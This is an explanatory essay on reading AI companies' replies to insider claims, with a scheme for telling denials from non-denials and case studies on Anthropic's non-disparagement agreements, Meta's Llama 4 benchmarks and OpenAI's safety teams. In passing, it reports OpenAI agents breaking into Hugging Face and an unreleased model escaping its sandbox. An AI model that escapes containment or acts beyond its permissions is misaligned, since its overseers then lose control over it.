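# How AI companies answer damaging claims from insiders, and how to read the answers

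## Insider claims, company replies and how to compare them

People who work or have worked at artificial intelligence (AI) companies sometimes publicly accuse them of carelessness, broken promises or deceit, and the companies usually answer. An insider claim is an allegation about a company based on the knowledge of a current or former employee, executive or board member, or on a leaked internal document. The companies are mainly the "frontier" developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and Elon Musk's xAI.

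Outsiders can seldom settle such a dispute themselves, because test logs, launch calendars and executives' messages stay inside the company unless someone leaks them or a court orders their release. For months, readers may have little more than the accusation and the company's reply, so it helps to know how each came to be written.

### The forms a claim takes

Resignation posts get the most attention. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Posts are short, and retelling shortens them further. The Next Web noted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling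 with our lives* (2026) that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, but had not called it fake.

Essays leave more room for argument. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit after three and a half years and gave his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He argued that AI firms are not "nearly careful enough" and that caution suffers because OpenAI rushes from one release to the next, as The News International reported in *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A week later he told NPR's Scott Simon that the culture at OpenAI was broken, in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). Some essays describe suspicions more than events. Another researcher leaving OpenAI, quoted by Scripps News, wrote that the erosion of the company's principles "may already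 be underway".

Open letters carry more signatures than individual claims but give less detail. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that more than 1,100 staff of leading AI firms signed a petition in July 2026 for a mechanism to "deliberately pace" AI development. The petition was more a request to the US government than an accusation.

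When an insider talks to a reporter instead, the public gets the words second or third hand. Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, repeated journalist Karen Hao's account that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told staff she was not comfortable with Sam Altman, the chief executive, leading them to human-level AI. Nolan was writing about The OpenAI Files, a dossier that two watchdog groups had compiled from legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters. Much of the material was already public, and repeating an allegation in a post, an article and a dossier adds no independent evidence for it.

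Testimony is rarer and carries more risk for the speaker, because knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in October 2021 after giving internal documents to The Wall Street Journal.

### The forms a reply takes

Answers to Coxon's posts came through several channels within a week. Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), posted that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. The Next Web noted that Anthropic itself had still not responded. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* later quoted a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards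 in the industry". The spokesperson pointed to the company's tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development. On 13 September the chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026). The same post says that OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets.

Those statements do not carry equal weight. A spokesperson speaks for the company, and so, in practice, does a chief executive on television. Hubinger gave a personal estimate. Fortune (2026) treated him as one of two current employees who had confirmed some of Coxon's assertions. That seems right, because his post is further insider evidence and only loosely a reply. Anyone who stopped reading on 9 September would also have concluded that Anthropic had not responded.

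Companies can also give longer replies. A blog post can reproduce documents, as OpenAI's did in March 2024 after Musk, a co-founder and former board member, sued it. A memo to staff may leak, or its author may publish it, as Mark Zuckerberg did with his note to employees after Haugen's testimony. Staff can check such a memo against what they saw, so its author has some reason to be careful with facts, but also wants to keep up morale. Court filings have the strictest requirements. Under US federal rules, a defendant's formal answer to a complaint, unlike a press statement, must admit or deny each allegation or say that the defendant lacks the knowledge to do either, and the court generally treats any allegation the defendant doesn't deny as admitted.

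### What happens to a reply before it reaches print

Many company replies respond to an email from a reporter. For an investigation, the reporter sends a "no surprises" letter. It usually contains the main assertions in bullet points, a request for an interview and a deadline, according to *Seeking Comment for Your Investigation*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network. The subject may get a day or a month to reply, and the Panama Papers reporters allowed four weeks. Alix Freedman, head of ethics at Thomson Reuters, recommends telling the subject what the reporter understands to be true and asking for a correction, with evidence, if it is wrong.

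Before replying, a company sees the claims but usually not the article. Before 60 Minutes broadcast its interview with Prince Harry, Buckingham Palace demanded to see the report as a condition of considering a response. The programme refused and the Palace did not respond, as PRNEWS recounted in *Buckingham Palace's 'No Comment'*. A company may therefore be answering a summary that is vaguer or harsher than the published article.

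The newsroom then cuts the company's statement. Freedman says editors have no duty to print irrelevant material. In a discussion that Ragan summarised in *New York Times reporters talk about seeking comment*, Mike Isaac, a technology reporter at The New York Times, described companies that send "a wall of words" unrelated to the story and complain when the paper leaves it out. The company may think the cut removed relevant context, and readers can't tell who is right without the full statement.

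Companies give part of their answer without a named source. A spokesperson may ask to speak "on background", which at The Verge means that the reporter can use the information but attributes it to a "company spokesperson". In a piece quoted by Talking Biz News, the site's editor, Nilay Patel, complained that this lets companies give their point of view "without being accountable for it". Background talks can also improve or redirect a story. In an excerpt published in *When NY Times tech reporters reach out for company comment* (Roush, 2026), Sheera Frenkel of The New York Times recalled a technology company that told her she was on the wrong track and kept using a strange phrase about its work policies. She said she found the story in what the company was avoiding.

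Reporters sometimes ask for comment late, because a company that hears early may warn its staff to keep quiet or hand the story to a rival outlet, and replies sometimes arrive after publication. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained. Constantin (2026) added this response to *OpenAI preparedness team* in an update dated 18 August. Ways of handling the press also vary wildly between technology companies and change within them, according to a reporter in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog*. A one-line reply tells a reader less if the company always sends one line than if it normally answers in detail. Before concluding that a company ignored a charge, a reader can check for the full statement, a later version of the article and what other outlets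 printed.

### Comparing a claim with its reply

In an invented example, a former employee writes that "the company cut safety testing from six weeks to one to meet a launch date, executives knew, and this was reckless". The allegation has four components that a reader can check separately: the length of the testing, the reason for the cut, the executives' knowledge and the judgement that it was reckless. Test logs would settle the length. Planning documents might show the reason, and emails might show whether executives knew. People who agree on those three components could still disagree about whether the cut was reckless.

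The employee may also know some parts of a claim firsthand and others only secondhand. Someone on the testing team saw the testing schedule get shorter but may only have heard that executives approved the change.

After reading the reply, give each component one of five statuses:

- Specifically denied: the company states that this component is false, in words that later evidence could prove wrong.
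- Generally denied: the company rejects the allegation, or this component, without committing itself to anything that evidence could refute.
- Conceded: the company accepts the component, outright or by stating something that entails it.
- Redescribed: the company puts its own word or framing in place of the insider's and leaves the reported facts uncontradicted.
- Unanswered: nothing in the reply bears on whether the component is true.

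If two statuses fit, it is better to record the one based on more specific words. It also helps to list the claim's components before reading the reply, because readers who start with the reply tend to remember only the points the company chose to address.

Suppose the company responds through a spokesperson, who says, "This account is inaccurate. We streamlined our testing this spring, and safety remains our first priority." Alternatively, the company might write in a blog post, "Testing took one week, where earlier models took six. New software ran the same tests faster. We made the change in February, before anyone had proposed a launch date, and we would call it overdue modernisation."

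| Component | Spokesperson's line | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Length: six weeks to one | Redescribed | Conceded |
| Reason: to meet a launch date | Generally denied | Specifically denied |
| Knowledge: executives knew | Generally denied | Unanswered |
| Judgement: reckless | Generally denied | Redescribed |

"Inaccurate" covers the whole allegation without identifying which part is wrong. "Streamlined" is more specific, but it is consistent with a cut from six weeks to one. The blog post discloses the number a headline writer would want. It also gives a reason for the cut that a single January email proposing a launch date would disprove. "We made the change" does not establish whether any executive knew, and the reader should not assume an answer.

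The spokesperson's line sounds firmer but gives an outsider almost nothing to check. It could still be true, because the company may be innocent on every count and bad at writing statements. The author of the blog post may also be lying about February. The statuses record what a company has committed itself to, not whether each component is true.

Real replies often have less substance than either invented one. OpenAI responded to Robinson's claims by saying that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to the line The News International printed. A company can do that and still leave too little time between launches, so the reply answers neither of his points, at least in that version. Anthropic's claim about the strongest safeguards in the industry compares it with its rivals, but Coxon had accused a rival too, so the claim doesn't rebut his charge of irresponsibility.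 The spokesperson also said that AI would bring "unprecedented risks", which concedes part of his premise.

### Two classifications built to protect reputations

Public relations scholars have two standard ways of sorting replies. In *Image repair discourse and crisis communication*, William Benoit (1997) says an accusation hurts a company only if an audience holds the company responsible for an act and finds the act offensive. A company can deny the act or blame someone else. It can evade responsibility by pleading provocation, ignorance, accident or good intentions. It can make the act seem less offensive, for example by praising its own record, attacking the accuser or relabelling the act, as the retailer Sears did when it described allegedly unneeded car repairs as preventive maintenance. The remaining strategies are corrective action and mortification, Benoit's term for confessing and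 asking forgiveness.

Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory adds predictions about which reply suits which crisis. Coombs sorts crises by how much responsibility the public assigns to the organisation. The public assigns very little when the organisation looks like a victim, as with a rumour, some for an accident, and a great deal for a deliberate misdeed. Earlier crises and a bad reputation make a crisis more threatening. The organisation then chooses among denying the crisis, diminishing it and rebuilding its standing through apology or compensation. According to the theory, more contrition is not always better. A full apology for an accident costs more than an excuse, earns no more goodwill and can lead people to suspect something worse.

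Both men set out to help organisations protect their reputations, and for that purpose, Benoit writes, "perceptions are more important than reality". He doesn't advocate lying, and he advises a company at fault to admit it immediately, partly because a false denial can wreck its credibility later. Still, researchers in this tradition test replies by how audiences react to them. In an experiment on a product-harm crisis, *Prescribing versus describing* found that reducing offensiveness did more for a company's reputation than Benoit's other four strategies. *No Excuses*, by Bagley, Stein and colleagues, uses its own data to argue for mortification and corrective action. Neither result shows whether a company using the strategy was telling the truth.

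Neither Benoit's scheme nor Coombs's helps a reader work out whether the former employee's allegation is true. Under Benoit's, the invented spokesperson's line is a denial with some self-praise, whether the testing lasted six weeks or one. Under Coombs's, the allegation is a rumour if it is false and a misdeed if it is true, so a reader would have to know the answer before classifying it.

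## Denials, and answers that only sound like denials

Benoit's scheme puts every denial under one heading, but denials differ a great deal in how much the company commits itself to. Take the invented employee from the previous section, who alleged that a company cut its safety testing from six weeks to one. The company could give any of these answers:

- "Testing took six weeks, the same as for our last model." This is a specific denial, and the test logs could prove it wrong.
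- "These allegations are false." This is a general denial. If the logs later show one week, the company can explain that it meant the part about the executives.
- "It is offensive to suggest that our engineers would gamble with people's lives." This is a non-denial denial. It sounds like a denial but, read literally, leaves the damaging component uncontradicted.
- "Safety remains our first priority, and we keep improving our tests." This is a general reassurance, a statement about the company's values, record or efforts that disputes nothing in particular.

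Neither the offended answer nor the reassuring one addresses the six weeks. They differ mainly in tone, which matters because a reporter on deadline may well summarise the offended answer as "the company denied the claim". Fewer people would misread the reassuring answer as a denial. If an article says only that a company "denied" something, it helps to find the company's own words.

### Watergate

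The term "non-denial denial" comes from the Watergate scandal. Ben Bradlee, the editor of The Washington Post, is usually credited with coining it, and his reporters Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein made it widely known through their book *All the President's Men* (1974). In the 1976 film of the book, Bradlee's character complains that President Nixon's people insult the reporters' ancestry but never say the story is wrong.

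Some replies were firmer. On 10 October 1972 the Post reported that Nixon's re-election campaign had run a programme of spying and sabotage against the Democrats. A campaign spokesman called the story "not only fiction but a collection of absurdities", then refused to discuss its specific points, saying the matter was in the hands of the authorities. Calling the story "fiction" contradicts it, so this was a general denial, and it was false on the main point.

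Two weeks later the Post received a denial that was true. Woodward and Bernstein had written that Hugh Sloan, the campaign's former treasurer, told a grand jury that Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, controlled a secret campaign fund. Sloan's lawyer denied that Sloan had told the grand jury this, and he was right, because nobody there had asked Sloan about it. But Haldeman did have authority over the fund. The White House used the lawyer's denial to attack the whole story, even though it was evidence only about what Sloan had told the grand jury.

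### How true words mislead

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained why listeners take more from a sentence than its words contain. He argued that people in a conversation assume they are cooperating, with each saying what is true, relevant and about as informative as the occasion requires. When a remark seems to fall short, the listener looks for an unstated meaning that would make it cooperative, which Grice called an implicature. In his best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and praises only the student's English and attendance. The professor must know that the reader wants to hear about philosophy, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at it.

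A speaker can cancel an implicature, which is something a sentence suggests without stating, but cannot cancel the sentence's literal content without self-contradiction. Readers can therefore test whether a company's reply denies a damaging claim by adding the claim to the end of the reply and checking whether the result contradicts itself. "Safety remains our first priority, and we cut testing to one week" may be hypocritical, but it is consistent, so the first half does not deny the cut.

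Speakers can use true statements to create a false impression, which is called paltering. In January 1998 the broadcaster Jim Lehrer asked President Bill Clinton to confirm that he had had no sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern. "There is not a sexual relationship," Clinton answered. The affair had ended the year before, so the present tense made his answer defensible, but most viewers heard a denial that it had ever happened.

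Todd Rogers, Richard Zeckhauser, Francesca Gino and colleagues studied paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, in *Artful Paltering* (2017), with two pilot studies and six experiments involving more than 1,750 participants. In one pilot, more than half of 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School said they had paltered in at least some of their negotiations. In the experiments, participants took part in or judged negotiations in which one side told the truth, paltered or lied outright. Palterers tended to get better terms than honest negotiators, but they were more likely to end with no deal and to damage their reputations if the other side found out.

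People who had paltered thought it more ethical than lying, pointing out that each statement was true. The people they had misled cared about the false impression and judged paltering about as harshly as lying. They judged it more harshly still when it answered a direct question, and a reporter's request for comment consists of direct questions. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after investigating the data in four papers, which did not include *Artful Paltering*. She denies misconduct.

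Paltering implies intent, which outsiders can rarely see. A company's lawyer may choose "unclear" over "secret" to mislead people, or because the only contract the lawyer had seen was unclear.

### When denying works better than apologising

Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin, Cecily Cooper and Kurt Dirks compared denial with apology in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004). Participants watched a recorded interview with an applicant for an accounting job who was accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. Some heard that the applicant hadn't known the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. Others heard that the applicant had done it on purpose to please the client, a failure of integrity. The applicant then either apologised or denied responsibility.

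Apology restored more trust when the accusation concerned competence, and denial restored more when it concerned integrity. The researchers explain that people forgive a single mistake fairly easily, because competent people make mistakes too, but treat a single dishonest act as a sign of character. An apology for dishonesty therefore confirms the dishonesty and restores little trust. In a second study, evidence came out after the applicants had responded. Applicants who had apologised did better if the evidence showed guilt, and those who had denied responsibility did better if it showed innocence.

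Many damaging insider claims concern integrity: a broken promise, a lie to the board, a hidden contract. Going by these results, a guilty company has a reason to deny such a claim for as long as it expects the proof to stay hidden, so a bare denial is weak evidence of innocence. A non-denial denial may appeal for the same reason, because it can pass for a denial now and the company can still defend its wording if documents leak later, but the experiments didn't test that. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (2007), a later paper by the same four researchers, tested a reply that neither confirmed nor denied the charge and found that it generally repaired trust no better than the weaker of the two other responses. Participants were judging a stranger in a short scenario, and people who have followed a company for years may react differently.

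### Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements

A public exchange in the summer of 2024 on LessWrong, an internet forum popular with AI safety researchers, illustrates most of these distinctions. A few weeks earlier, news had broken that OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' vested equity (company shares they had already earned) at risk. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, wrote that he was confident, from private information he couldn't share, that Anthropic had done something similar.

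Habryka claimed that Anthropic had asked at least one employee to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the agreement secret. He also claimed that Anthropic had offered significant money for the signature. He said he knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, though he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad. The secrecy matters most here, because if former staff can neither criticise a company nor explain why they are silent, outsiders will take their silence for contentment.

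Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in the thread. *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* on LessWrong collects his side of the exchange. The account was new and unverified, but a commenter noted that Jack Clark, another co-founder, had confirmed on Twitter that the comment was Anthropic's official position, so it counts as a company reply.

McCandlish first wrote that Anthropic had "never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity". This is a specific denial that a single contract could disprove. Habryka hadn't alleged that Anthropic did this, but he had compared Anthropic with OpenAI, so Anthropic was fair to point out the difference. Threatening to take away shares people have already earned puts much more pressure on them than withholding severance they were never owed.

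McCandlish then conceded the first part of Habryka's claim, and more of it than Habryka had alleged. He said Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms "by default in severance agreements" and in some employment contracts outside the United States. A commenter called aysja objected that he had not addressed secrecy or financial pressure. The objection seems right about secrecy but slightly harsh about financial pressure, because the concession is relevant to it: severance is normally a payment to people who sign.

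McCandlish also called these "narrow cases". Habryka replied that a default term in every severance agreement sounded like the opposite of narrow. Another commenter pointed out that companies usually offer severance only to people they fire or lay off, and that someone who left Anthropic in mid-2023 said they were never offered such an agreement. Habryka accepted that this made the phrase much more accurate. Whether the cases were narrow depends on how many people received the agreements, and McCandlish gave no number.

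The argument then turned to McCandlish's statement that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, "and we regret that some previous agreements were unclear on this point". Habryka called the claim that they were unclear a straightforward lie. He was very confident that at least one agreement had been perfectly clear in forbidding the signer to mention the non-disparagement clause. A former employee then confirmed that his own contract was "very explicit" that he couldn't discuss the agreement's existence or terms.

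McCandlish's sentence wasn't shown to be literally false. "Some previous agreements were unclear" is true if two of them were unclear, whatever the others contained. Grice's test gives the same result, because adding "and others expressly banned people from mentioning them" wouldn't contradict it. But few readers would have expected that addition. Habryka had alleged secret agreements, and a cooperative speaker who knew of an explicit ban would have mentioned it, so readers reasonably concluded that unclear wording was the most serious problem. One commenter offered to bet on how a randomly chosen reader would interpret the sentence, and would probably have won. Such a bet is the right way to settle an argument about implicature. In the terms of the previous section, McCandlish redescribed the secrecy component.

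The exchange therefore didn't establish that the statement was a lie. *Artful Paltering* would predict this disagreement, because people who feel misled judge a statement by the impression it gave them, while the people who wrote it judge it by its wording. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a later critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats the charge of a lie and cites the former employees' accounts. Unless the post draws on people who hadn't already spoken in the thread, it doesn't strengthen the evidence that the explicit clauses existed.

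McCandlish may also have believed what he implied. The former employee who contradicted him added that he wouldn't be very surprised if McCandlish hadn't known about the explicit agreement. A startup founder in the thread quoted a severance template from his law firm that suggests how this could happen. One clause bars criticism, and a separate clause makes the "terms and contents" of the whole letter confidential. Someone who had seen only a template like that might honestly call it unclear whether a signer could mention the first clause. Ignorance is a better excuse for McCandlish than for Anthropic. By his own account, the company had been going through its standard agreements since 1 June, and it could have checked the signed ones before making an official statement about them.

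"We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement," McCandlish wrote in a follow-up post when asked to clarify. He said Anthropic's claim was that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, even if a non-disclosure term had previously prevented it.

The opening is a cancellation in Grice's sense. It withdraws what readers had inferred from "unclear" but puts nothing in its place, because declining to claim that something never happened doesn't amount to admitting that it did. "Whether or not" has the same effect in the next sentence. Habryka noticed, wrote that he felt McCandlish hadn't answered his question, and asked him to confirm that at least some employees had been asked to sign confidential agreements. The follow-up is the latest comment on the subject in McCandlish's listing.

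By then Habryka hardly needed the answer, since a signatory had publicly described his own contract. A plain yes would still have been useful, because outsiders couldn't tell from one person's account whether Anthropic had done this once or routinely. Confidentiality owed to other signatories might explain a refusal to discuss individual cases, but it seems less likely to have prevented Anthropic from saying yes without naming anyone.

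Anthropic handled the remedy better than the admission. In its first statement, it promised not to enforce the agreements against people raising safety concerns. Neel Nanda, a former employee, asked whether it would still enforce them for everything else. He later reported that Anthropic had released him from his "entire concealed non-disparagement", not just the part covering safety. He took this as a good sign but noted that other employees' position remained unclear. The follow-up partly clarifies their position by freeing everyone to say that they signed, though it doesn't free everyone to criticise the company.

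The startup founder also defended the terms themselves. He had received two severance templates, one from an investor's human resources department and one from a law firm, and each contained both clauses. He argued that companies want them because former employees may give a one-sided account of a dismissal, which the company can't safely answer, and because keeping the terms confidential stops the next person from demanding the same payment. Another commenter thought the episode would be "somewhat less bad" if a lawyer had put the clauses in a first draft unprompted, and quite bad if Anthropic's leaders had asked for them or had kept them over an employee's objection. The argument is reasonable, but it only concerns how serious the conduct was. Common use doesn't make an agreement less secret, and Anthropic itself conceded that routine use of non-disparagement terms conflicted with its mission.

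### Meta's Llama 4 scores

Meta's reply to a claim about its Llama 4 models was fairly direct but still left a good deal open. Meta released the models on 5 April 2025 with strong scores on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Users soon complained that the models performed worse than the scores suggested. An anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum, supposedly by someone who had resigned from Meta over the matter, alleged that managers had proposed mixing benchmark test questions into the training data. A model trained that way can score well by memorising the answers.

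Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, responded on X two days after the release to claims that Meta had trained on test sets. "That's simply not true and we would never do that," he wrote. He said his best understanding was that the quality was uneven because outside services had not yet gotten their versions of the models working properly.

Al-Dahle's denial is specific. He named the conduct he was accused of and called the claim untrue, and a search of the training data for benchmark questions could prove him wrong. "We would never do that" is a general reassurance and adds no evidence.

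In January 2026 the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, who had recently left Meta after years as its chief AI scientist. LeCun said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Many readers took this as an admission that Meta had cheated, and concluded that the April denial was false.

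LeCun's words don't support the second conclusion. A developer could tune three versions of a model, one for conversation, one for mathematics and one for programming, and report each version's score on the test that suits it best. The published table would then describe a model that nobody can download, even if the developer had never trained on a test question. LeCun can therefore be right about which model was tested even if Al-Dahle is right about what the models were trained on.

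Part of what LeCun described was already public in April 2025. LMArena is a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers without knowing which is which. Meta had entered a version of its Maverick model tuned for conversation, and it ranked second. Meta's launch announcement labelled that version experimental, but LMArena's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when it was added to the site.

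The denial may well have been true, but readers would have been wrong to infer from it that the scores were a fair guide to the released models. It is harder to say whether Al-Dahle encouraged that inference. He blamed the uneven quality on early technical problems and didn't mention the choice of versions, but he was writing a short post about a particular rumour. LeCun's account also needs some caution. He was a senior insider, but he led research outside the team that built Llama 4, and "fudged a little bit" doesn't identify which benchmarks, which versions or who decided.

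### OpenAI's replies to Leike and Robinson

When companies respond with general reassurance, they are usually answering accusations about their priorities and culture, which are hard to deny specifically. OpenAI has faced two such accusations from prominent safety staff, more than two years apart.

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control future AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and explained why on X. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* quotes him saying the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (computing power). He also wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he worried OpenAI wasn't on course to be ready for the next generations of models.

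In a first post, Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer note on 18 May. Silicon Republic quotes them as writing that OpenAI had called for international governance of advanced AI before such calls were popular, helped to pioneer the assessment of catastrophic risks and put a great deal of effort into releasing GPT-4 safely. They also wrote that they weren't sure when future models would reach their safety bar for release, and that it was fine if this delayed releases.

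Robinson's charges in October 2026 were broader. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026) and that the resulting failures were growing with the technology. He cited the break-in by OpenAI's own agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, includes his more specific charge that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe.

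The same article includes more of OpenAI's reply than The News International, which ran a single line. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He listed changes under way, including better security in testing environments, more work with outside evaluators and closer monitoring during training.

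| Component | What OpenAI's reply contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Leike: his team was short of compute | Nothing | Unanswered |
| Leike: safety came second to products | Past safety work; willingness to delay releases | Redescribed |
| Leike: more effort must go into preparing for the next models | Agreement that there is more to do | Conceded |
| Robinson: OpenAI rushes between launches without enough care | It keeps capability within what it can manage, and slows down when needed | Generally denied |
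| Robinson: OpenAI's agents went rogue during testing | New security and monitoring | Unanswered |
| Robinson: he met no colleagues from aviation or nuclear safety | Nothing | Unanswered |

The compute shortage was the easiest of Leike's points to check. In July 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised his team's research 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. If the team had been getting its share, Altman and Brockman could have said so in their note, but they didn't. Fortune reported in the same month as the note, from unnamed sources, that the team had never received that much and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. The omission doesn't prove Leike right, because a company may have commercial reasons to keep its computing budget private, but the note doesn't rebut what he said about compute.

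A list of past achievements is a poor answer to a complaint that a company has changed. OpenAI could have handled GPT-4 with great care in 2023 and let safety slip afterwards, which is roughly what Leike alleged. In May 2024, nobody could yet test the promise to accept delays, because it was about the future.

Pusateri's reply is better, because readers could check part of it on the day he gave it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) had reported in August that the company paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* covers the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) places that decision in the same week as Robinson's essay. So OpenAI does sometimes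 pause training and hold back models. But nobody can check the "when we need to" part of the reply, because OpenAI decides when it needs to, and Robinson's complaint was about that judgement.

Of the two examples, the Astra decision is the stronger evidence against him, because the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests and the company gave up a launch before the public had used it. OpenAI paused training after a model had already escaped, which fits his description of a company that finds its problems by running into them.

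## Disputing the description instead of the facts

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the safety testing of its models from months to days. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, asked about this, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and suggested that it wasn't "very fair" to say testing had been reduced. The spokesperson didn't say how long the tests now took, so readers had no reason to revise the newspaper's figures.

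A company disputes the description when it rejects the word or framing used for an event without contradicting the facts reported. Suppose again that a company has cut its testing from six weeks to one. "We wouldn't call that a cut" disputes the description. "Testing still took six weeks" denies the facts. "Testing took one week because a contractor had already spent five weeks on the same tests" is a correction, because the company accepts the one week but adds a checkable fact that changes what a reader should believe happened.

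A company may have good reason to object to a word, since insiders and headline writers choose loaded ones, and many people will remember "slashed" after they have forgotten the figures. Readers can check whether the objection is only about the word by removing it, listing the facts both sides accept, and seeing whether the two accounts still differ on anything that matters to them. If they don't, the dispute is about a label, but any remaining factual difference has to be settled with evidence. Often the company hasn't made clear which facts it accepts, and then the test at least shows readers what to ask it.

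### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI created the Preparedness team, its group for assessing catastrophic risks, in 2023. On 15 August 2026 the Financial Times, citing several people with knowledge of the matter, reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over preparedness for particular areas, such as biological and cyber risks. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had moved to studying the dangers of self-improving AI. 龙's *OpenAI内部动荡加剧* summarised the article in detail for Chinese readers.

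Three days later OpenAI replied to outlets that had repeated the story. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The spokesperson added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

TNW left its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) unchanged but added a note at the top containing this statement. In the note, TNW points out that the Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report, describes the division of the work among existing teams as "not in dispute", and admits that it should have sought comment before publication. Engadget received the same statement and, in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), apologised for "the inaccurate information". It added that it "understands" that Scandinaro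 is no longer head of preparedness, "which is the only change to the team".

That last remark goes well beyond what the spokesperson said on the record. Reporters often write "understands" when a source has told them something without agreeing to be quoted. The source was probably at OpenAI, though Engadget didn't say so. If the remark is right, the Financial Times got the facts wrong as well as the choice of word, because moving one manager doesn't split up a team.

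| Component | OpenAI's statement | What Engadget "understands" |
|---|---|---|
| The Preparedness team no longer exists | Specifically denied | Specifically denied |
| Different people lead the biological and cyber work | Conceded | Unanswered |
| That division was new in July | Unanswered | Specifically denied |
| Scandinaro stopped running the team | Unanswered | Conceded |

Setting aside the word "disbanded", both sides accept that OpenAI still does the work and that different people lead its biological and cyber parts. They may still disagree about whether anything besides the team's head changed in July. That matters because, as TNW argued, outsiders and staff could hold a named team responsible for judging when a model had become too dangerous, and its head could see all the risks together. OpenAI's reply partly addresses this concern by identifying Jain, for the first time, as the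 person overseeing the work. But it doesn't name the three research leaders or say which teams they belong to. Organisation charts from June and August would answer most of these questions.

Brockman's comments fit badly with the idea that only one job changed. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as saying that the restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Few executives would describe replacing a single manager that way, but he may have been describing a wider change. Chen (2026) had reported in July, in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over from the departing head of safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also mentions a Wired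 report of a "messy reorganization" of the teams that oversee alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models.

Retelling also blurred an earlier OpenAI statement. According to 凤凰网's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), another Chinese summary of the Financial Times article, OpenAI had described recent executive departures as part of streamlining before its stock market listing. TNW applied the same explanation to the splitting up of the team's work. Readers of TNW's version would think OpenAI had already acknowledged and explained the break-up, and would take the denial on 18 August for a retreat. The Chinese summary could be the one that is wrong, but it isn't safe to treat "streamlining" as an admission about the team.

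### The case for OpenAI's reading

More than a year before the dispute, OpenAI was already saying that several teams shared its preparedness work. In April 2025, after an earlier head of Preparedness had stepped down, a spokesperson told Obsolete that these included the teams responsible for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness after that, and in February 2026 it hired Scandinaro from Anthropic for the job. So when OpenAI referred to a Preparedness team, other teams could still be doing much of the preparedness work. Some of the newspaper's sources may have mistaken an old arrangement for a new one.

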